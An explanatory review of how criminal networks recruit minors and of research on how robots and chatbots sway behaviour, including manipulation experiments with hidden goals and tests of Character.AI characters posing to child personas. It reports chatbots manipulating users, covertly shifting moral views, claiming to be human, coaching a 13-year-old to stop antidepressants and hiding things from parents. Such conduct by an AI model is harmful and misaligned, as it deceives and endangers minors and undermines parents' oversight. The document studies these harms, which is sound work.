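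Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this *violence as a service*. In the arrangement it describes, one person orders and funds the attack, another searches messaging apps and gaming platforms for someone to carry it out, and a third supplies the weapon and transport. The child usually doesn't know who hired him, so he can reveal little after an arrest. Europol told ABC News that recent offers in Sweden ranged from €3,000 to €40,000, and that recruits are often never paid, particularly if police catch them. Some recruits also want the status of belonging to a famous gang.

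O'Meara Daly (2026) writes in *Addressing the recruitment of young people into criminal drugs networks*, a review for the EU's drugs agency, that recruiters present crimes as challenges or missions, which Europol calls *gamification*. A boy who has accepted a "mission" may think about completing it rather than about the victim. The warning signs differ from those of sexual grooming. There may be no special friend, only unexplained money or debts, a sudden trip to another town, or vague talk of a job.

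In April 2025, Europol set up a taskforce called GRIMM, which now links police in 11 countries. Blackburn reports in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests* (2026) that in its first year the taskforce identified more than 1,400 people connected with such violence. Between the taskforce's launch and June 2026, investigators attributed at least 10 contract killings in Western Europe to minors, along with more than 100 other crimes involving children. They have continued to pursue organisers. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) describes the August arrest of a 21-year-old Swede suspected of training young recruits and supplying their weapons.

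Sweden has the most detailed figures. Prosecutors there recorded 102 murder-related cases with a suspect under 15 in the first eight months of 2024, up from 31 a year earlier, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Sweden's justice minister said that 52 children under 15 were involved in trials for murder or attempted murder in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Gangs have recruited children as young as 11. Swedish law did not allow anyone under 15 to be prosecuted in those years, which made younger children useful to people who wanted to avoid prison themselves. Some recruits cross borders. Danish police arrested a 15-year-old Swedish boy near Copenhagen in July 2025, and prosecutors say he had travelled there to kill someone, as B.T.'s *Svensker kan blive den yngste dømte for drabsforsøg på bestilling* (2026) reported when his trial opened.

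Such cases are a small part of serious offending by Swedish children. Karlsson and Westlund (2025), in *Children under 15 who commit serious offences*, studied offences that police had formally investigated, which numbered just over 3,500 in 2023. Murder and attempted murder were very rare. Assault was the most common offence, and many violent acts began as quarrels between children who knew each other. Social services already knew nearly nine in ten of the children, and almost half had a psychiatric diagnosis. Just over a quarter of the boys in the 2023 sample were involved in a criminal network.

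Those findings are evidence against the idea that an online offer can persuade any teenager to carry out a shooting. But Karlsson and Westlund studied all kinds of serious offence, and a child who answers an online advert may differ from one who grew up around a gang. Their study also did not cover older teenagers, who carry out many of the contract attacks.

### Drug networks and money mules

Most recruitment into Swedish criminal networks happens between children rather than through anonymous adverts. For *Children and youth in criminal networks*, Tollin, Angerbrandt and Jonsson (2025) interviewed 28 former members, most of whom had joined as children and later recruited younger ones. Typically, someone aged 15 to 20 recruits a child of 12 to 15 to store, carry and sell drugs. The recruiter can move more drugs with a crew of two to five, so he gets ahead by recruiting.

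Tollin and colleagues compare this process to sexual grooming. The older teenager is present in the neighbourhood and appears to live well, and sometimes the child makes the first approach. They then spend time together daily, and the older one sets tests and hands out rewards unpredictably. Many children don't realise that by accepting an offer they have agreed to take orders for a long time. Debts, threats and violence prevent them from leaving. The interviewees described starting with serious crimes, including weapons offences, rather than working up from minor ones.

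These recollections come from people who stayed involved long enough to have something to recount, so they would not include a child who refused the first errand. BISI's *The Role of Youth in Sweden's Organised Crime* cites a 2024 police estimate that about 1,700 minors were active in Swedish criminal networks, or 13% of all participants.

A *money mule* lets criminals move stolen money through his or her bank account, usually for a share of it. The work looks harmless because the mule never meets the person who lost the money, and the offer can resemble an ordinary online job. Europol says criminals draw young people into money laundering and online fraud, among other offences, according to Digital Watch's *Europol warns of rising online exploitation of minors*. O'Meara Daly notes that British gangs also use children to move and store cash along with drugs. Neither source gives the number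 of underage mules, so the scale is much less clear than for contract violence. A parent might notice payments from strangers, or a new friend's interest in a child's bank card.

According to O'Meara Daly, Europol found that minors are implicated in over 70% of criminal *networks*. ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People* gives the same figure as a share of criminal *markets*, such as drug trafficking or fraud. The second claim is much weaker, since one case involving a minor would be enough to count a whole market. Neither version measures what share of offenders in organised crime are minors.

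### Paid sabotage

Russia and Ukraine have each accused the other's intelligence services of hiring children through messaging apps. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, counted 365 minors whom Russian services had recruited for sabotage and terrorism from 2024 to 2026, about 26% of all such recruits, according to InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026). Arson was their most common task. The youngest were 13 and had set fire to railway equipment, 112.ua reports.

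Ukrainian prosecutors give a much smaller number than the SBU. Since the full-scale invasion in 2022, they have named 45 recruited minors as suspects, and courts have convicted 23 of them. Some recruits were too young to prosecute, and the prosecutors and the SBU may define recruitment differently. The prosecutors' figure is more reliable for proven cases, while the SBU's may be closer to the number of children recruiters reached.

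In Russia, Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counted 240 minors accused of sabotage since the invasion of Ukraine. Officials said 205 of them had acted for money, and only five said they opposed the war. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026), recruiters typically hid the purpose, telling teenagers that a fire was part of an insurance fraud or a business feud. The article also mentions reports of blackmail and cites the human rights group Memorial, which says Russia's own security service entrapped the suspect in a growing number of war-related cases. The count of accused minors doesn't distinguish entrapment cases from the others.

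Russian handlers offer recruits of all ages from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes, according to Charter 97 (2026). Some children did not know they were working for anyone. Near Kharkiv, 15- and 16-year-olds photographed Ukrainian air defences as part of what they thought was a "quest" game. Warrell and Miller (2026) say Russia's security service had organised the game.

Some minors act for reasons other than money. The SBU says that recruiters also exploit teenagers' wish for company and recognition, and that those who have family conflicts or are bullied by classmates are especially vulnerable. Some recruiters wrongly assure them that they are too young to be punished. Ukrainian police say in Мирний (2026), *Russians exploit teenagers' emotional vulnerability to involve them in crimes*, that recruiters tailor their approach to each girl and may use her money troubles,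 lack of support, wish to go abroad or fear of being held liable for an earlier offence.

### Networks that coerce

Some online groups target children solely to cause harm. Their members compete to share the most violent material, and they push minors to produce it. Europol's *The rise of online cult communities dedicated to extremely violent child abuse* (2025) gives the preferred age of victims as 8 to 17. The groups look for children who seem vulnerable, particularly those with depression or suicidal thoughts and those from sexual or racial minorities. They find some of them in online communities for mutual support.

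The offender is intensely kind to the child at first, while collecting the child's address and the names of relatives, and then moves the conversation to a private, encrypted channel. Once the child has shared an intimate image or a secret, the offender threatens to show it to family or friends unless the child does more. Demands include further sexual images, self-harm, suicide attempts, and violence against animals or other people. Each time the child obeys, the offender gains new material for blackmail and the child finds it harder to confess to an adult.

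Victims can become offenders in this way, and Europol has found cases in which group members attacked relatives or passers-by. Nobody has a reliable count of victims. The FBI told ABC News that it was investigating more than 450 people tied to violent online networks, a category that includes criminal gangs. In Europe, Fortune's *A third of EU terror suspects arrested last year were under 18* (2026) describes official warnings that violent online networks increasingly lead to attacks offline. Its headline figure includes terrorism suspects regardless of how they were drawn in, so it doesn't measure coercion.

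Europol's warning signs include secrecy about online activity, withdrawal from family and friends, sudden mood swings, new symbols or slang, and clothes that cover the arms or legs in warm weather. Most of these are weak evidence on their own, since many teenagers hide their screens and spend hours alone. Possible injuries, or fear after receiving a message, are more specific signs. A child who has already obeyed a demand may expect punishment, so an adult will probably learn more by first asking what someone is threatening to do than by asking what the child has done.

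### Why criminal recruitment can be faster

A gang recruiter can often state the task and the price in the first exchange, whereas a man who grooms a child for sex usually has to conceal what he wants until she trusts him. The recruiter needs only one act, and if one teenager refuses, he can ask another. He therefore does not need long grooming, which explains why so many recruits know almost nothing about the person they are working for. Recruiters instead deceive them about who is paying, what the act is for, how likely arrest is and whether the money exists.

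The two processes become more alike once the child has agreed. A debt can hold a young drug courier much as an intimate image holds a victim of sexual blackmail. Both kinds of offender benefit when the child has no adult to tell, and both may start with something small. Tollin and colleagues describe drug networks that combine a long personal relationship with open payment, so the two processes differ in degree rather than in kind. O'Meara Daly cites a review by Adamse and colleagues that identifies two routes with no deceptive recruiter at the start: some young people ask to join, and others grow into a group gradually through people they know. Research has concentrated on active recruitment, although gradual entry may be more common.

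Which human comparison is useful for an AI system depends on how the system approaches the child. A companion chatbot that professes affection and discourages other friendships can be compared with models of sexual grooming. An AI agent that offers a small payment for an errand would be more like a recruiter offering a job, and the child might have no relationship with it. Teaching children to distrust a stranger who becomes too close would do little to prepare them for the second case.

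### Offenders' use of AI

Police and child-protection bodies have documented offenders using AI to make images. In June 2023 the FBI warned that victims, including minors, were reporting that offenders had turned their ordinary photographs into sexual images, often for blackmail. This removes a step from the coercion that Europol describes, because the offender no longer has to persuade a child to send anything. In Thorn's survey, 1 in 25 teenagers said they had been the victim of an AI-generated nude image, and 7% had seen one of another child. These figures include images that classmates made as a cruel joke and images that adults made for extortion.

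There is much less evidence of AI conducting the conversation itself. Catherine De Bolle, Europol's director until May 2026, told ABC News that AI and the number of young people online had created "heaven for criminal networks", but gave no case in which a model had written to a child. Europol's 2025 account of coercion networks describes their methods in detail without mentioning AI. The closest well-documented cases involve adults. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that romance scammers were using a Telegram bot, built partly on its Claude model, to write emotionally persuasive messages.

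There are few technical obstacles to using AI this way. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to rewrite old Perverted-Justice chats in the style of present-day teenagers, and corrected the results by hand. An offender could get the same help, even in a language he speaks badly. The child would see only ordinary messages, and investigators might learn of the AI only from the offender's devices or from the company that ran the model. The small number of public cases is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens.

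## Experiments on how far machines change what people do

In the peer-presence experiments, the presence of other people changed adolescents' choices. Other researchers have run experiments with machines in place of those people. Their trials with minors are few and small, and mostly concern schoolwork or eyesight. The experiments with adults are much larger, and some measure what people do with their money or what they sign.

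### Children and robots that gave wrong answers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and in most rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in about a third of those rounds. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with robots in place of Asch's helpers.

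Researchers told 43 pupils aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, England, that they were taking an eye test. They randomly assigned 21 to take it alone and 22 to take it beside three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The robots answered aloud first and were wrong in 12 of the 18 rounds. Children who worked alone gave the right answer 87% of the time, and those with the robots 75%, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. These figures compare two groups, although the article reads as though the same children took the test twice. In the six rounds where the robots were right, the children beside them did no worse than those alone, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

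In the same study, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' wrong answers, which is not the same as 74% of children conforming. Each round offered two wrong lines, so a wrong answer picked at random would have matched about half the time. If a quarter of all answers were wrong, the children repeated the robots' mistake in a little under one round in five.

Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults, a third of them alone, a third with three people who gave wrong answers and a third with the robots. The people made the adults less accurate, but the robots did not. One of the researchers thought the robots were too small and toylike to influence adults, and some adults said afterwards they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning. However, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment by Salomons and colleagues in which people did conform to a group of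 robots.

No children took the test alongside other children, so the study can't show whether a robot influences a child more or less than a classmate does. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who had given the robots names and treated them as participants. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be social pressure, with the robots standing in for their owners. Children could similarly defer to a chatbot because a school or parent had recommended it.

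### Teenagers and a robot that argued

The robots in Plymouth only announced their answers, whereas a chatbot can give reasons. *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) tested the effect of reasons on 40 Swedish high-school students with an average age of 17.7, some of whom must already have turned 18. Each student discussed eight true-or-false questions with a robot with a human-like face. The questions were about electric circuits, which the students had covered in class. The student answered, the robot agreed or disagreed and gave four arguments, and the student then chose a final answer. The robot argued for the wrong answer on the two easiest questions.

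Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases. They switched in 83 of the 94 disagreements where the robot was right (88%) and 34 of the 45 where it was wrong (76%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who knew the subject well were no harder to sway than the rest. Of the 40 students, 25 gave up a correct answer for a wrong one at least once.

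On questions where the researchers varied the robot's manner, students also aligned with it more often when it seemed certain (94% of the time) than when it seemed unsure (71%). *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) found that children stop trusting a chatbot that is too confident when wrong. The two findings may be compatible, because the Swedish students received no feedback on their answers and so had no way to discover the robot's mistakes. A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to confront a friend is in much the same position, because there is no answer key to check the advice against.

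Students with more experience with language models were more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers. The researchers compared many traits in a small group, so this finding could easily be due to chance, but it fits with what some teenagers say. A middle-school student interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a Chinese study, said they would "definitely believe" a chatbot that contradicted an answer they were unsure of. The trust these students described was mostly limited to schoolwork, and another student dismissed a chatbot's unconditional agreement as temporary and unreliable emotional support.

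*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reports a smaller Swedish experiment in which 22 secondary students worked through a geometry problem with a robot. The robot proposed a wrong solution after all of them had produced evidence for the correct one, which made it harder for the robot to persuade them. Three students accepted the wrong solution immediately, 11 gave in after a debate and eight held out.

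Neither experiment had a comparison group that reconsidered its answers without a robot, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. The students also had good reason to trust a machine that researchers had brought into their school, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

### Warm replies and difficult goodbyes

Companion chatbots rely on warmth more than on argument. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied how adolescents respond to that warmth, using 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored his or her ideas for a group project. In the *relational* version, the chatbot spoke in the first person, expressed feelings and promised always to be there. In the *transparent* version, it was kind but said that AI has no feelings, and it talked about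 what generally helps students. The conversations were almost equally long, and both end with the pupil deciding to speak to the group.

Among the adolescents, 67% preferred the relational chatbot for their own use, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. The parents' figures were 53%, 29% and 18%. These percentages exclude people who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure. Including the 31 adolescents in that group lowers the share of adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot to about 60%.

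Adolescents also rated the relational chatbot higher on several five-point scales. The widest gap was in emotional closeness, at 3.62 against 2.83 for the transparent chatbot, and trust was 3.95 against 3.64. Helpfulness was 4.29 against 3.88, a larger gap than the one for trust, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful. That would mean a company could remove the emotional language without making the chatbot less helpful, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

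Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot tended to have worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who chose the transparent one. On scales where 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation, parents rated family relationships at 46.6 in the first group and 51.9 in the second, and the adolescents rated their own anxiety at 51.3 and 44.9. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so these differences are imprecise, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether these difficulties lead to the preference. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

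Isolated teenagers may like a chatbot without being more likely to do what it says. In an online experiment with 354 people, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, found that those who reported more social exclusion conformed less to opinions attributed to AI. Exclusion did not reduce their conformity to human opinions. In Kim and colleagues' study, adolescents read someone else's conversation and no chatbot asked them for anything, so the study did not test compliance.

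Observing how users respond when a companion chatbot replies to their goodbye comes closer to a test of behaviour, because they have said they are leaving and then either leave or stay. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that companion apps use emotional tactics, from arousing curiosity to inducing guilt. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that software had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They found signs that teenagers can develop such feelings. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial.

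The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the collection shows that these feelings occur but not how common they are. It does cast doubt on whether reminders that a chatbot is not a person work. The transparent style made adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study feel less close to a chatbot they had just read about, but a user with months of shared history may know that the companion is software and still feel bad about logging off.

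### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to study what a manipulative model can achieve. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through crowd-working platforms. Each participant considered a question about public policy, finance or health, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide $1,000 between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements to take.

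Participants first recorded their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. One version of the model was instructed to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. The other had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was explicitly instructed not to deceive. Everyone then recorded their opinion again and chose whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and whether to give up or risk part of their own bonus payment.

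The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an act are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not. The ratio is the odds among people who chatted with the model divided by the odds among those who read the cards, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, 34% of card readers signed the petition, compared with 40% of those who chatted with the model when it had manipulative instructions, a ratio of 1.34. The brackets below contain 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

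| Act | Told to manipulate | Given only a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign a petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: donate from bonus | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: ask to see an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: invest bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health: ask to see an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
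| Health: pay for a supplement trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Only two of the six acts, signing the petition and investing the bonus, show a clear effect. The investment result is more striking because participants believed they could lose money. After talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 62% invested, compared with 52% after the cards. Participants' beliefs changed more than their behaviour. In finance, the odds of people becoming much more committed to the fund they already favoured were nearly five times as high with that model as with the cards. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference, perhaps because the model's safety training made it repetitive on medical subjects.

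The cards were themselves one-sided and probably persuaded some people, so the model's effect might have been larger if it had been compared with no information at all. However, the petition always supported the side the participant had ended up on, so signing it did not necessarily mean that the model had changed the participant's mind.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate.

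Yet using more than three times as many cues made little difference to what people did. The petition attracted 40% of participants in one group and 39% in the other, and none of the policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. The instructed version changed more beliefs on some finance and health measures, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations.

Part of the explanation is that different cues went with different results. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position, while those who encountered attacks on another group, or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them, were more likely to change their beliefs. A simple count of cues combines these opposite results. Most of the persuasion may also have come from the ordinary arguments that both versions used, with the cues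 adding little.

These are correlations and could mislead. A model might use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked a little. Guilt might also work better on a 13-year-old who regards an AI companion as a friend than on a crowd-worker who has just met a chatbot and has no reason to feel obligated to it. A low count of manipulative cues is therefore poor evidence that a model can't change behaviour, though the count is still useful for finding replies that no child should receive.

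### Facts, personal details and action

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports large experiments in which British adults discussed politics with language models. With one model, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message, and with another it was 52% more persuasive, a difference of about three to three and a half points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained a month later.

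According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the replies were persuasive in large part because they were rich in facts, and personalisation added only a little. They also cite earlier work by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The findings may differ because the messages were tailored in different ways. Neither result is much evidence about an AI companion with a year of a teenager's confidences in its memory, which is far more material than an experimenter normally has.

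The research above concerned opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same methods get people to act. They had models talk to 14,779 British adults for an average of about seven minutes, either about a real petition or, in the control group, about something neutral. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

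Conversations with the model raised the share of participants who signed petitions by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Participants also gave somewhat more to the organisations behind the petitions. The versions of the model that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Among the single strategies, helping people plan exactly how they would act and building up from small commitments to larger ones raised signing slightly more than the rest.

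Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between changes in attitudes and changes in action, but they may have missed one. They compared 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, and all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation from which to detect a correlation. Their other, more informative explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it and whom the model moved to act.

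This suggests that the risk may be greatest for minors who already have the idea in mind. A boy who has thought about truancy for weeks may need only some encouragement and a plan from a chatbot, while one who is content at school may ignore the suggestion. It also means that a chatbot can get a young person to carry out a task without changing their beliefs.

In an experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people discussed feminism aloud with a language model. The model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, but its sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion. The experiment could have missed an effect, because there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison. Sycophancy did affect how people experienced the conversation. If that holds for AI companions, sycophancy may keep a teenager talking while other parts of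 the conversation persuade them. Even a version of the model with no instruction to take a side shifted opinions in a feminist direction.

The most alarming result on lasting influence comes from one of the smallest studies. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their judgments moved in the intended direction without their noticing the attempt, and the shift had grown two weeks later. Their views on how severely to punish the behaviour did not change. Persuasion usually fades, as it did in the political experiments, so this result needs repeating with many more people before anyone relies on it.

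### From adult volunteers to minors

The adult experiments could underestimate or overestimate the effect on minors. Robots swayed children aged 7 to 9 but not adults, which suggests that adult experiments underestimate the effect on young children. For adolescents, the evidence is mixed. Younger participants in Kim and colleagues' study trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but age made no difference to how human it seemed. Culture could matter as much as age. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so even a good study of American teenagers might not apply elsewhere.

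The stakes were small in all of these experiments. Nobody lost more than a bonus of a few dollars, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more demanding acts. An effect of 20 percentage points on signing a petition does not imply a similar effect on running away or self-harm, which fear, pain and other people can prevent. The results apply better to milder tasks, since typing a name and email address into a website is disclosure of personal information and paying from a bonus resembles a small purchase.

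The experiments used conversations of only a few minutes, so they probably understate the risk from companions that teenagers use every night. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour may be getting people to engage with it, since their own participants were paid to do so. Teenagers who use companions already engage with them without being paid.

In most of these experiments, somebody had also told the model what to achieve. The results are therefore most informative about cases in which a company, an offender or an agent's owner has set a goal, and less informative about a persona that drifts into urging a girl to leave home. Simulated conversations are an imperfect way to study such cases. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with software playing the user, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5%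 for the instructed model and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the other. A test in which software poses as a child may therefore overstate how often real children encounter manipulation.

Better evidence is hard to get because researchers may not harm people to see whether harm is possible. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to induce real harm even in adults. They made up the funds, supplements and charities in their experiments, then debriefed participants and gave them a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. The limits are tighter for children. In Plymouth, both the school and the parents had to consent, the task was harmless, and the researchers told the pupils afterwards that the robots had been trying to trick them. No ethics committee should approve a trial in which a chatbot urges 14-year-olds to hide an injury from their parents.

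Researchers could instead randomise which users get a protection. A company could remove guilt-inducing farewells from its companion app for a random half of its existing teenage users, then compare how long each group stays after saying goodbye and how late at night they log off. Nobody would face a new risk, but the control group would still be exposed to a feature the company suspects is harmful, so the trial should be short and end as soon as the answer is clear.

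## What chatbots have urged minors to do

Researchers controlled the machines in those experiments, so the results cannot show how often ordinary chatbots urge minors to do something harmful. Two American criminologists, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, ran an anonymous online survey of a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. They asked the teenagers whether they had ever experienced any of 13 kinds of harmful interaction with a chatbot, and published the results in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026.

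### What teenagers report

The main finding, that 47.1% had experienced at least one of the 13 harms, almost certainly refers to chatbot users rather than all the teenagers surveyed. Florida Atlantic University's press release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, describes it both ways. But only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot, while 85% gave entertainment and 65.6% gave advice as a reason for using one. Those figures must therefore be shares of users, and the harm figures appear alongside them. Hinduja also speaks of "nearly half of young users", and Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, reads the figure the same way.

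The first column of percentages below comes from the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*. The second column is each figure multiplied by 60.2% to estimate the share of all teenagers.

| What teenagers said a chatbot had done | Share of users | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% | about 19% |
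| Manipulated or pressured them | 23.1% | about 14% |
| Encouraged them to act unethically or illegally | 18.7% | about 11% |
| Prompted them to risky behaviour | 15.2% | about 9% |
| Exposed them to messages about self-harm | 14.7% | about 9% |
| Exposed them to messages about suicide | 13.0% | about 8% |
| At least one of the 13 experiences | 47.1% | about 28% |

With roughly 2,090 users in the sample, the sampling error in these figures is only a percentage point or two. It is less certain what the teenagers meant by their answers. Hinduja and Patchin list the promotion of self-harm among the experiences they studied, but in their results they describe the 14.7% as users "exposed" to self-harm messages. That would include a teenager whose chatbot wrote a horror story with an injury in it and, arguably, one who received a warning and a helpline number. "Unethical" behaviour could mean anything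 from copying homework to theft.

The figures also vary surprisingly little with the seriousness of the experience. Messages promoting suicide were reported by 13.0% of users, and encouragement to do something unethical by 18.7%. Perhaps a minority of heavy users on character services have all of these experiences. Careless answers would also produce this pattern, because they inflate the figures for rare experiences most. For example, if one user in ten had answered yes or no at random, a true figure of about 11% for self-harm would have shown up as 14.7%.

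Users in this sample also turned to chatbots for personal reasons unusually often. Of these users, 60.1% had sought friendship and 49.2% had sought emotional or mental health support, while only about a fifth of users in the Pew survey had sought emotional support or advice. The teenagers may have taken "conversational AI chatbot" to mean a companion chatbot. If so, the harm figures are more accurate for companion chatbots than for ChatGPT used for homework.

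Teenagers may also underreport manipulation, because they can report it only if they notice it. The adults whose moral judgments a chatbot secretly shifted did not notice the influence.

Thirteen-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to report uncomfortable questions, pressure to reveal secrets, and encouragement towards illegal acts, risky behaviour and self-harm. They were about as likely to have used a chatbot, so greater use does not explain the gap. They may choose different characters, or stay in conversations that an older teenager would end. Boys, white teenagers and heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm. The researchers found the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive because earlier studies had found that LGBTQ+ youth face more risk online.

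None of the published figures measure whether minors did what a chatbot urged. The 18.7% includes teenagers who simply closed the app along with any who went on to steal something. To count the tasks that minors did because a chatbot urged them to, a survey would have to ask what teenagers did next and whether they had already meant to do it.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* recorded young people's keystrokes in AI apps rather than relying on memory. Keystrokes can show which topics the young people raised, but not what the chatbots replied.

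### Adults posing as children on Character.AI

Tests in which adults pose as minors record the chatbots' replies. ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group for parents, ran one of the most detailed in 2025 with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety organisation, and published it as *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Adult testers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a Character.AI account for each. One child had depression and autism, and another had just moved to a new state and had no friends there. The youngest was below the service's minimum age, so her account gave her age as 13, but the tester told every chatbot that she was 12.

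For each child, the testers picked ten characters that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked with each of these 50 characters for 15 minutes and made the child's age clear within the first five minutes. They dropped 24 characters that gave dull or repetitive answers and talked with the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes or more.

The testers logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, or roughly one every five minutes. They classified 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism or hate speech.

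Chatbot characters repeatedly encouraged secrecy from parents. One, presented as an 18-year-old boyfriend, advised a 14-year-old to hide their relationship. When the tester wished that the parents would go away for a weekend, the character devised a hoax to get them out of town. Another character, from *Star Wars*, told a 13-year-old that she was too young for her antidepressants, suggested that she stop taking them, and coached her on hiding this from her parents. The tester had already said that a doctor prescribed them and had described serious symptoms.

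The medication case is probably the most worrying in the report. The tester mentioned the pills, but the character first suggested stopping them. A real child could have followed the advice that evening, and her parents might not have found out for weeks. Many of the other suggestions made sense only inside a story. For example, when a 13-year-old agreed to live on a pirate ship, a 21-year-old pirate proposed robbery and a staged kidnapping, which few children would attempt.

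Some characters damaged the child's trust in other people without asking for anything. One, based on Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, insisted to a lonely girl that the only two friends who came to her birthday party had come to mock her. Others claimed to be human, including one called Autism Therapist, which said it had years of training and a degree in economics.

Character.AI's filters interrupted several sexual scenes. They also blocked a tester's description of self-harm and displayed a helpline, but when she then used a slang term for self-harm, the character responded as if it were a pleasant activity.

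### How the testers shaped the results

In many of these conversations, the tester supplied the idea. A tester posing as a lonely 14-year-old boy told a superhero character that school and his parents kept the two of them apart. The character first suggested using his free time better and negotiating with his parents. It praised the idea of smuggling his phone into school, and explained how to hide it, only after the tester proposed it. A homework character agreed to pose as a school friend in its messages at the tester's request. Another character, Autism Therapist, praised a 13-year-old for lying to her parents so that she could visit a 19-year-old man.

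If a real boy had already decided to take his phone to school, the chatbot would not have induced the task, but it would still have made the task easier and removed a possible objection. The petition experiments suggest that this effect is not minor, since conversation with a model mainly influenced people who already agreed.

The choice of characters also affected the count. A flirtatious stepsister and a teenage boyfriend are romantic by design, and the testers flirted back. The testers also dropped dull characters, so they spent more of the 50 hours with lively ones. But real teenagers presumably drop dull characters too, and the testers based their invented children partly on documented conversations between real children and Character.AI.

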